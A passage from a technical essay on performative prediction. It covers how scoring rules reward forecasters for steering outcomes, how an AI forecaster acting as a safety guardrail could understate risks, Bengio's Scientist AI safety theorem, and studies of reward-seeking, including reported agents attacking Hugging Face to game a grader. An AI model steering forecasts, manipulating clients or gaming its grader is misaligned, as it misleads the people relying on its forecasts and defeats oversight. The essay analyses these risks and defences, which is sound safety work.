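where C is the misreport cost. The first term is the expected score of a truthful forecaster when the probability is f(q). It is higher when the outcome is more predictable, so the forecaster can gain by making the event more predictable, even at some cost in accuracy.

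For example, suppose an accurate forecast would be 70%, and each percentage point added to the report raises the true probability by 0.2 points. Under the quadratic rule, the report with the highest expected score is 76.7%, which raises the true probability to 71.3%. The gap between the report and the true probability lowers the expected score by 0.0028, but the outcome has become more predictable, so the expected score still rises from −0.2100 to −0.2073. A forecaster who cares only about the score, and is unwilling to give up any expected score, would therefore misreport.

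### The size of the error

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, worked out how large these errors can be. For a yes-or-no event, the result follows from differentiating the expected score, which can also be written as G(q) + G′(q)(f(q) − q). The derivative is

G″(q)(f(q) − q) + G′(q)f′(q).

At the best report this is zero, unless the best report is 0 or 1, so

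q − f(q) = f′(q) × G′(q)/G″(q).

The error equals the influence of the forecast, f′, times the slope of the expected-score curve, divided by its curvature. This is the stake formula with b = f′(q)G′(q). The slope G′(q) is how much more the forecaster scores if the event happens than if it doesn't, so the scoring rule gives the forecaster a stake in the event. Multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies both the slope and the curvature by ten, so higher pay doesn't change the error.

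The formula also shows that an accurate report can be best only if the forecast has no influence at that point or both outcomes give the same score. Under the three common rules, the scores are equal only at 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that if nature draws f at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best report is almost never accurate.

The next table shows how far, in percentage points, the best report overstates the true probability when the influence is 0.2. For true probabilities below 50%, the errors are the same size in the other direction.

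| Best report | Logarithmic | Quadratic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 75% | 4.1 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| 90% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 13.1 |
| 99% | 0.9 | 9.8 | 19.2 |

Under the quadratic rule, the error is the influence times the report's distance from 50%, so it is at most half the influence. In simulations with yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues found cases that reached this limit whenever the influence was 0.5 or less.

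Strong influence can produce much worse forecasts. In their example of a bank run, the probability of a run is

f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9),

so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate. Under the quadratic rule, the accurate forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected loss of 0.09. But a forecaster who announces that a run is certain raises its probability to 94.6% and has an expected loss of only 0.054. The highest-scoring forecast is therefore both inaccurate and the most likely to destroy the bank.

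### Can another scoring rule fix this?

For yes-or-no events, a client can make the error as small as they like by choosing a rule whose slope is small compared with its curvature. If G′(q) = e^(Kq), then G″(q) = Ke^(Kq), and the error is the influence divided by K. With an influence of 0.2 and K = 20, the error is one percentage point at every probability.

Such a rule still favors some accurate forecasts over others. Because G′ is positive everywhere, the forecaster scores better when the event happens, so in the bank example the rule favors forecasts that make a run likely. The client can reverse the rule so that the forecaster scores better when there is no run. With K = 20, the best report is then 7.6%, and the true probability is 9.2%. This is much better for the bank, but the client has to know which outcome is harmful to choose the right version of the rule.

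The larger problem is that the stakes become extremely uneven. With K = 20, a small misreport lowers the expected score 28 times as much near a probability of two-thirds as near one-half. Reducing the error to a tenth of a percentage point requires K = 200, which raises the ratio to about 300 trillion. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a client can't sensibly pay an expert millions of dollars for accuracy at one probability and a few cents at another, and that a model trained with such a rule might forecast badly wherever the stakes are low. They also proved that every rule with a similarly small error has this defect, even between probabilities of 25% and 75%.

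With three or more outcomes, no proper rule makes the error arbitrarily small. When the influence is weak, the largest error the client must accept is at least proportional to the influence. The general form of the bound suggests why. Probability can only move back and forth along one line when there are two outcomes, but with three, a change in the forecast for one outcome can shift probability between the other two. The curvature then has to be large relative to the slope in every direction at once.

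Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts with five outcomes under the quadratic rule. They generated 1,000 random ways for the forecast to influence the probabilities and found the best report in 948 of them. They measured the error by squaring the errors in the five probabilities, adding them and taking the square root. The average error was 0.100, about the same as moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. Half of the errors were between 0.042 and 0.138.

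These numbers describe forecasts with a lot of influence. The straight line the researchers fitted to their results implies an average influence of about 0.56, so a change in the forecast could move the true probabilities by more than half the size of that change. A central bank's inflation forecast might have that much influence, but most forecasts don't. The simulations also assume that the effect is linear and that the forecaster knows it exactly.

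### Salaries and audits

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds the possibility of catching a forecaster who misreports. A financial institution that publishes a false figure, for example, may have to hand over its internal documents. Let p be the probability before the forecast has any effect, and suppose the true probability moves a fraction α of the way from p to the report. If the expected penalty from an audit is a(q − p)², the best report under the quadratic rule is

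q = p + α(2p − 1)/(2 + 2a − 4α),

as long as the denominator is positive and the result lies between 0 and 1. For p = 0.70 and α = 0.2, this gives 76.7% without audits and 72.5% with a = 1. Larger penalties bring the report closer to 70%, but no finite penalty makes 70% the best report, because the audit's expected cost is also flat around the truth.

Chan proposes dropping the scoring rule and paying a fixed salary. Only the audit penalty then depends on the report, so the forecaster does best by reporting p. But this works only if an audit can reveal what the forecaster should have reported. Chan acknowledges that a wrong forecast may look as plausible as a correct one, and that it is unclear how anyone would penalize an algorithm this way.

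Chan also compared the three common rules numerically and found that none of them produced the reports closest to the truth at every probability in this model. The formula for the error favors the logarithmic rule, but Chan's comparison uses the same audit penalty for every rule, so the penalty has less effect when the scores vary more.

In Chan's second model, an extreme forecast makes the result less certain, so it isn't always clear what the truth is. Supporters might stay at home if they read that their candidate is almost certain to win. If the candidate has a 90% chance before anyone publishes a forecast, reporting 90% lowers the chance to 64%. Chan counts 90% as the honest report, although it is wrong by 26 points once voters have read it. A report of about 78% would still be accurate after voters read it. Under the quadratic rule without audits, a report of about 70% has the highest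 expected score, and it leaves the candidate with an 84% chance.

### Learning from the results instead

The incentive to influence events disappears if the forecaster treats the probability as fixed when choosing a report. Suppose a model forecasts 50% in the earlier example, where an accurate forecast would be 70% and the influence is 0.2. The event then happens 66% of the time, so the developer retrains the model to report 66%. The next two rounds give 69.2% and 69.8%, approaching 70%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several training methods of this kind lead to accurate forecasts under suitable conditions, and that prediction markets come close if no trader has much influence on the price. When several accurate forecasts exist, the starting point determines which one the process reaches.

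Retraining doesn't always lead to a stable forecast. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. If the model predicts 90%, the patients get the care and 20% of them die. After retraining, it predicts 20%, the patients don't get the care, and 90% die. No forecast matches the death rate it leads to. Under the quadratic rule, the report with the lowest expected loss is exactly 70%, the highest at which patients don't get extra care. Its expected loss is 0.13, compared with about 0.41 for a report just above 70%.

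### Forecasts for each possible decision

The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one assuming it gives the extra care and one assuming it doesn't. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that accurate forecasts always exist if each one applies to a specific decision and the forecast affects the outcome only through that decision. Here the accurate forecasts are 20% with the extra care and 90% without it.

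Ordinary scoring rules still don't reward truthful reports of both forecasts. The hospital can score only the forecast for the decision it makes. The death rate is 90% without extra care and 20% with it, and outcomes are easier to predict at 90%. The forecaster therefore does best by truthfully reporting 90% without extra care and falsely reporting a higher rate with it. The hospital then withholds the care and never tests the false forecast. The forecaster's expected loss is 0.09, whereas truthful reports would have led to the extra care and an expected loss of 0.16. Boeken and colleagues also construct cases in which the forecaster gains by misreporting the probability for the decision the client makes.

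Hudson's solution is to ask two forecasters and pay each their own score minus the other's. If the patients become easier to predict, both scores improve equally, so neither forecaster gains. Suppose both falsely report 95% with extra care. Either one can switch to the truthful 20%, which persuades the hospital to provide the care. The truthful forecaster's expected loss is then 0.16 and the other's is 0.7225, so the truthful one expects to gain 0.5625. Hudson proved that when both forecasters know the true probabilities and the client acts on the most favorable forecast for each option, the client chooses the best option in every equilibrium. No other kind of rule that treats all outcomes alike can achieve this.

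Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks that forecast eight outcomes for each of eight possible actions. The training deliberately rewarded models for influencing which action a simulated client chose. Models trained without competition became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate about the actions overall, and the client's results soon stopped improving. With competition, accuracy and the client's results both kept improving. Competition also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned to manipulate.

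Competition removes only the stake that the scoring rule creates. If both forecasters want the hospital to save money on extra care, they can report the same false probability and lose nothing, since their scores cancel. Either could do better by reporting honestly, but only if the difference in scores is worth more to that forecaster than the savings. Hudson's main proofs also assume that the forecasters have the same information, although the experiments included a version in which their predictions differed.

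Boeken and colleagues offer two other remedies. A client can pay the forecaster in proportion to how well the decision turns out, and add a small proper score for accuracy. The added score must be small enough not to make a worse decision attractive to the forecaster, and a score that small leaves a lot of room for misreports. Suppose the client measures results on a scale from 0 to 1 and knows only that the options' average results differ by more than 0.05. The accuracy score can then have a range of 0.05, which gives a quadratic rule a curvature of 0.1. A forecaster with a tolerance of 0.001 could then misreport by 14 percentage points.

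The other remedy is to estimate the misreport cost directly, so that the forecaster gets no credit for making events predictable. For a forecast of q that applies to n similar cases, of which a fraction r turn out to be yes, the estimate is

(r − q)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

The second term corrects for luck. If the forecast was 70% and the event happened in 75 of 100 cases, the estimated penalty for misreporting is 0.0025 − 0.0019 = 0.0006. On average the estimate equals the true penalty, which is zero for an accurate forecast, however unpredictable the events are. The method requires at least two cases for every decision the client makes, so a hospital with many similar patients could use it, but a government deciding whether to go to war could not.

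## Whether training would turn slack into steering, and what narrows it

A forecaster with a stake in the result picks whichever report within the slack benefits them most. A trained model may have just as much slack but no tendency toward one end of it. Its errors would then push people's decisions in different directions, and many of these effects would cancel out. Steering requires errors that consistently push decisions toward the same outcome.

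This matters most when a forecaster serves as a safety check. Suppose an AI agent proposes actions, and a company carries out only those that a forecasting model says have less than a 1% risk of serious harm. Under the quadratic rule, a model that should report 4% loses less than 0.001 in expected score by reporting 0.9%. One such report might do little damage, but if the model understated the risk of every step in a harmful plan this way, the company would carry out the whole plan.

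### Training without a stake

Bengio and colleagues try to prevent this by restricting what training can reward. In their design, Scientist AI, a model called the Predictor assigns probabilities to statements written in ordinary language. The developer fixes a dataset and trains the Predictor toward the posterior, the probabilities that follow from the data by Bayes' theorem. Only the posterior has zero training loss. They call the posterior honest because it doesn't depend on what anyone would do after reading it, although it can be wrong if the data are poor.

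The dataset records most text as something somebody said. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that states its product is safe. The record is evidence that the company made the statement, and the Predictor must separately estimate the probability that the product is safe. Recording text this way is meant to keep the model from adopting people's aims along with their words.

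The most important requirement is consequence-invariance, which means that training may penalize the Predictor for bad predictions but must never reward or select a Predictor for what happens after people act on its predictions. This excludes reinforcement learning on real-world results. It also excludes deploying several versions and keeping the one whose forecasts came closest to the outcomes, because that would favor versions that made events easier to predict. The developer may still add those outcomes to the dataset for a later model.

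One of the paper's examples is a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The chance of moving up equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is therefore accurate, so accuracy alone does not prevent steering. A forecaster could steer the number toward 10 by forecasting 75% whenever it was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above.

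A consequence-invariant Predictor can't do this, because it has to treat up and down alike. If it gives a 40% chance of moving up from 5, it must give a 40% chance of moving down from −5. It could still steer the number toward zero, since a pull toward zero from both sides is symmetrical. Bengio and colleagues point out this gap. They also expect partly trained models to break the symmetry by accident, so they require symmetry only of the training process.

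### Sorting imperfect models by their loss

Real training stops before the exact optimum, so the safety argument has to cover imperfect models. In the proposed system, the Predictor also estimates how likely a specified harm is if the system releases an answer and if it withholds it. The system withholds the answer if, by these estimates, releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount or more. A Predictor counts as dangerous if, according to the posterior rather than its own estimates, its answers over the whole deployment would raise the log-odds of the harm above a second limit despite this guardrail.

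Bengio and colleagues then group all possible Predictors into loss bands, each containing models with nearly the same training loss. Their theorem uses two quantities. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the model's weights are still random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training raises that share in any band. The theorem states that at every step of training,

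probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell. It equals the sum, over all bands, of the chance that the model is in the band times the dangerous share there. No share exceeds C_bad × R_shell, and the chances add up to 1. If at most one model in a billion is dangerous in each band, and training raises that share at most a thousandfold, the probability is at most one in a million.

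The level of the loss doesn't appear in the bound. A low loss limits the size of a model's errors, but the theorem is about how errors are arranged among models with about the same loss. It therefore allows for slack and concerns how likely a model is to use that slack harmfully.

The paper's argument that R_shell should be small is geometric. Suppose the models in a band answer a million questions, 100 of which matter for the harm, and the models' errors point in random directions. On average, the 100 critical questions account for 0.01% of the total squared error. The chance that they account for 1% or more is below 10^−7,800, by a formula in the paper's appendix. Bengio and colleagues also expect C_bad to be small, because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that would lead it to the dangerous models.

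The argument covers only harms that require many coordinated errors or very large errors. It also assumes that the posterior itself would be safe behind the guardrail, which isn't guaranteed, because many individually acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable risk. Bengio and colleagues exclude harm from honest mistakes, deliberate misuse and interactions among several Predictors.

### What the theorem assumes

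As Bengio and colleagues say, the theorem follows by simple algebra once C_bad is assumed to be limited. They formally require only that C_bad be finite, but the bound is useless unless C_bad is also much smaller than 1/R_shell. They acknowledge that neither quantity can be computed directly in practice. R_shell is especially hard to measure because a network with random weights almost never has a low loss, so a developer can't simply sample many untrained models from a low-loss band.

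Bengio and colleagues suggest a way to test the claim that dangerous models are rare. A developer could train many models independently and search those with similar losses for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would prove much less. If a perfectly reliable search found no dangerous model among 1,000, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence only that training produces one less than about 0.3% of the time.

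In one of the paper's examples, the Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. Seriously harming 100 users might take 100 wrong safety judgments per user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of the models in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

Errors in a neural network are seldom independent, because the network uses many of the same features to answer similar questions. Suppose all 10,000 judgments depend on one feature that represents how harmless a conversation seems. If this feature overestimates harmlessness in 1% of the models, 1% of them make all 10,000 errors. If the judgments depend on five such features that vary independently, and all five must be wrong to produce the errors, the share is one in ten billion. Both figures are far larger than the 10^−20,000 that independent errors would give. A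 thousandfold enrichment would also make the 1% figure useless as a bound, because it would raise it above 100%.

Bengio and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They call the calculation illustrative and note that the theorem doesn't assume independence, since R_shell is the actual share of dangerous models, however their errors are related. The theorem therefore still holds, but this leaves no estimate of how small R_shell is.

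They also argue that a model with a general fault would make errors on many other questions, which would raise its loss and put it in a different band. Giving false reasons for its answers would also raise a model's loss, because the Predictor can support an answer with written statements, each of which it assigns a probability, and training penalizes probabilities that contradict one another. A hidden goal would therefore have to show up in the explanations or cause a pattern of errors that raises the loss.

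For readers who doubt that C_bad is small, Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result that assumes nothing about C_bad. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior, and the system becomes as safe as the posterior would make it. This result doesn't apply to a model whose training stopped with some excess loss remaining. Lu and Bengio present the Predictor as one of several safeguards, along with limits on what agents can access, independent checks and monitoring. A company with those other safeguards depends less on R_shell being tiny.

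### Ten thousand questions in a billion

The reply about general faults works only if dangerous errors noticeably raise the loss. Suppose 10,000 questions in a billion are critical, and a model understates the risk by 0.3 on each of them. The squared error is 0.09, so together they add

0.09 × 10,000/1,000,000,000 = 0.0000009

to the average Brier loss. This is about a thousandth of an excess loss of 0.001, so the model would almost certainly stay in the same band as one that answered all the critical questions correctly.

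The geometric argument is also weaker for such questions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous models may be much more common if the loss is nearly flat in the directions that matter for the harm. Questions that hardly count in training create this flatness, because a model can change its answers to them a great deal while barely changing its loss.

For this reason, they require training to give safety questions a non-negligible share of the weight, though they don't suggest a figure. If the 10,000 questions carry 1% of the weight, the same errors add 0.01 × 0.09 = 0.0009 to the loss, which is 1,000 times as much as before but still within a tolerance of 0.001.

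None of this shows that a model would make these errors. That depends on whether something in training pushes its answers in a harmful direction.

### Traits that spread without being rewarded

Training can make a behavior more common even if the reward ignores it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how this happens with the Price equation, which biologists use to track inherited traits. Let s measure how much of a trait an answer has, and let ω be the factor by which a training step changes the answer's probability. Then

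change in the average trait = covariance of ω and s.

Suppose half of a model's answers have some trait, and a training step makes each of them 10% more likely and every other answer 10% less likely. The covariance between having the trait and the relative change in probability is 0.05, so the share with the trait rises from 50% to 55%. Those answers may have earned more reward for some other quality that tends to accompany the trait.

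The main experiment trained a very small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on four-option arithmetic questions that each came with a suggested answer from the user. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Soubki and colleagues varied how often the suggestion was right during training, then tested the models on 512 questions with wrong suggestions. Models whose training suggestions had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. Those whose suggestions had been right 10% or 25% of the time showed almost no such effect. Adding up the covariances step by step reproduced the measured changes to within 0.033.

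The trait was somewhat relevant to the reward, because copying a suggestion that is usually right is an easy way to be correct. But nobody had asked for it, and it persisted when the suggestions were wrong. Soubki and colleagues acknowledge that the Price equation accounts for changes between two versions of a model but can't predict how a training run will develop.

A forecaster could acquire a bias in the same way. Suppose a habit of reasoning lowers the Brier loss on ordinary questions by 0.001 but makes the model understate the risk by 0.3 on the 10,000 critical questions. If all questions have equal weight, the gain is about 1,100 times the added loss of 0.0000009, so training would favor the habit. This requires no signal from the consequences of the forecasts, so consequence-invariance alone doesn't exclude it. C_bad would have to limit this kind of accidental correlation.

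A model that acquired a bias this way would understate risks whether or not doing so served a particular outcome, so the bias isn't yet steering. A different accident of training could have made the model overstate them. The danger would be that people or other AI agents could exploit the bias, or that a harmful plan happened to depend on exactly those errors.

### Models that aim to please their grader

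More worryingly, training might produce a model that pursues a goal of its own. Researchers have looked for one such goal, reward-seeking, in which a model aims for whatever its grader will score highly instead of doing the intended task.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for reward-seeking in four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. The researchers further trained each version on invented documents, which taught it that its grader preferred one thing and that another authority, such as its users or the law, preferred something else. The later versions more often chose what the grader preferred. This fits the researchers' hypothesis that rewarding a model for its results is the main cause of reward-seeking, since a model can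 earn almost any reward by pleasing the grader.

The effect may not be general. In the LessWrong post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had published versions from before and after this type of training, and did not find it. Olmo 3 and the original model differ in too many ways for this to refute the original result, but it does show that reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect.

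The variety of the training tasks might explain some of the difference between models. A habit that helps with only one kind of task is reinforced only when that task comes up, while trying to please the grader can be rewarded on all of them. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out very rare, provided the training is diverse enough. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues introduce a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They checked it on several reinforcement-learning setups.

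Lu and Bengio describe an extreme case from July 2026. OpenAI's agents had found a shortcut to the answers in a cybersecurity test. The grader checked only the answers, but the agents believed it would also examine how they had got them. Roughly 700 agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the grader worked and make their results look legitimate.

These findings apply only partly to a model that does nothing but forecast. If a strictly proper rule scores its reports against past events, the model can't influence the outcomes, and it gets the best expected score by reporting the correct probability. Reward-seeking and truthful reporting then lead to the same forecasts. The forecasts differ when a person or another model does the grading, when the forecast affects the event, or when the model can tell that nobody will score the question. The last case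 arises constantly with a guardrail, because nobody finds out what a blocked action would have done.

A pure forecaster's training is also less varied, which by the toy model's reasoning should make reward-seeking less likely. But many AI forecasters are not pure in this sense. For example, Turtel and colleagues trained a general-purpose language model to forecast, and it could have kept tendencies from its earlier training. Bengio and colleagues avoid this by not starting the Predictor from an existing language model, so their argument doesn't directly cover the forecasters now in use.

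Hudson's small networks learned to manipulate a client when training rewarded them for it, which is the clearest evidence that training can teach a forecaster to steer. This result supports keeping a forecast's consequences out of the reward, but it doesn't measure how often steering would develop when manipulation isn't rewarded.

### Giving critical questions more weight

The most direct way to narrow slack where it matters is to give critical questions more weight in training. If they carry a share w of the total weight and the excess loss is e, their typical error can be at most √(e/w), by the earlier arithmetic for a category of questions. The table applies this to an excess Brier loss of 0.001, and its last column shows the limit for all the other questions.

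| Weight on critical questions | Largest typical error on them | Largest typical error on the others |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% (10,000 in a billion) | no limit | 3.2 points |
| 1% | 32 points | 3.2 points |
| 10% | 10 points | 3.3 points |
| 50% | 4.5 points | 4.5 points |

Raising the critical questions' weight from almost nothing to 10% rules out typical errors above 10 points on those questions and barely changes the limit for the rest. In practice, errors on the other questions might grow more than the table suggests, because the model's capacity and training time are limited.

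Giving critical questions more weight also works against biases that spread by accident. In the earlier example, the habit that improves ordinary forecasts by 0.001 still improves the overall score slightly when critical questions have 1% of the weight, since it gains 0.00099 on ordinary questions and loses 0.0009 on critical ones. At 2%, it gains 0.00098 and loses 0.0018, so training would discourage it.

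The weight given to each score must depend only on the question. Suppose a developer gives ten times the weight to cases in which an accident happened. For an event with a 1% chance, the report with the best expected score is then 0.1/(0.1 + 0.99), or 9.2%, so the rule no longer rewards truthful reports. Giving ten times the weight to every question about accidents, whatever the outcome, avoids this.

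Developers also have to know which questions are critical. That is easier for a guardrail than for a general forecaster, because the critical questions are all about how likely a specified harm is if the system releases an answer or withholds it. But giving those questions more weight doesn't add any evidence. For 10,000 questions in a billion to carry 10% of the weight, each must count about 11,000 times as much as an ordinary question. A model trained that heavily on so few cases might memorize the answers and do no better on new ones.

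### Averaging separately trained forecasters

Averaging the reports of several models removes some of the error that comes from chance in training. If k models share an error of size a, and each also has an independent error with a typical size of b, the average report has an expected squared error of

a² + b²/k.

If models share an error of 3 points and each has an independent error of 4 points, a single model is typically off by 5 points. Averaging ten models reduces this to 3.3 points, and adding more models can't bring it below 3.

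Averaging also limits what one bad model can do. Suppose nine models correctly report a 10% risk and a tenth reports 0.01%. The average is 9.0%. Averaging the log-odds instead gives 5.2%, because an extreme report counts for more on that scale. The median would stay at 10%. Using the highest of the ten reports would protect the company from up to nine models that understate the risk, but a single overcautious model could then block everything.

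How well this protects against steering depends on what makes a model dangerous. If each training run had an independent 1% chance of producing a dangerous model, at least two out of three would be dangerous only about 0.03% of the time, and even those two might not understate the same risks. But if the training data cause the problem, all the models are likely to have it. In the experiment by Soubki and colleagues, models from separate runs learned to follow wrong suggestions when the suggestions in training had usually been right. Averaging those models would have preserved the habit. Models trained on different data or by different methods offer better protection.

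### Rounding the published forecast

A client could round published forecasts to multiples of ten percentage points, which would remove most small misreports but enlarge the rest. Suppose a model overstates every probability by 2 points and the correct probabilities are spread evenly. After rounding, 80% of the published forecasts are the same as they would have been without the bias and 20% are 10 points higher, so the average shift is still 2 points.

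Rounding can even reduce the penalty for deliberate steering. A forecaster who knows the rounding scheme can misreport only when the belief is just below a boundary. For example, a belief of 64% would be published as 60%, but reporting it as 65% raises the published figure to 70%. If the forecaster does this for every belief within 2 points below a boundary, the published forecasts again rise by 2 points on average. If the client scores the exact report, this worsens the expected Brier score by an average of only 0.000027 per question, a fifteenth of the 0.0004 penalty for the same average shift without rounding.

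The client can close this loophole by scoring the published figure. The forecaster then loses 0.2 times the distance from the boundary on each misreport, an average of 0.0004 per question, the same as without rounding. The client can also choose the boundaries at random after receiving the report, so that the forecaster can't aim for them.

Rounding also makes honest forecasts less accurate. With bins ten percentage points wide, it adds about 0.1²/12 = 0.0008 to the expected Brier loss, nearly as much as the tolerance of 0.001 used in many of these examples. The effect on decisions can be much worse for rare risks, because every probability below 5% becomes zero. A safety check that blocks actions with a risk of 1% or more would then allow one with a 4% risk, even if the forecaster were honest. Rounding is mainly useful for stopping people from reading meaning into small differences, and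 a client could also do that by publishing an error margin.

### Raising the stakes

Paying an expert more per point reduces the effect of an outside interest on their report, but scaling up the scores used in training doesn't reduce training error in the same way. If a developer multiplies every score by ten, the excess loss also grows tenfold, and a typical error of 3.2 percentage points stays the same.

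With ordinary gradient descent, the change has the same effect as making each training step ten times as large. The typical error from random outcomes then grows by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, by the earlier formula for a model with one adjustable number. The change makes almost no difference with the Adam algorithm, because it divides its steps by the recent size of the gradients.

Higher stakes do help in training when the reward includes something besides accuracy, such as ratings from users who prefer higher probabilities. The ratings act like the bonus the analyst's manager paid for high forecasts, so multiplying the Brier score by ten while leaving the ratings alone makes the overstatement a tenth as large. Removing the ratings from the reward would eliminate this incentive, although the model might still make other errors that reduce the reward too little for training to correct.
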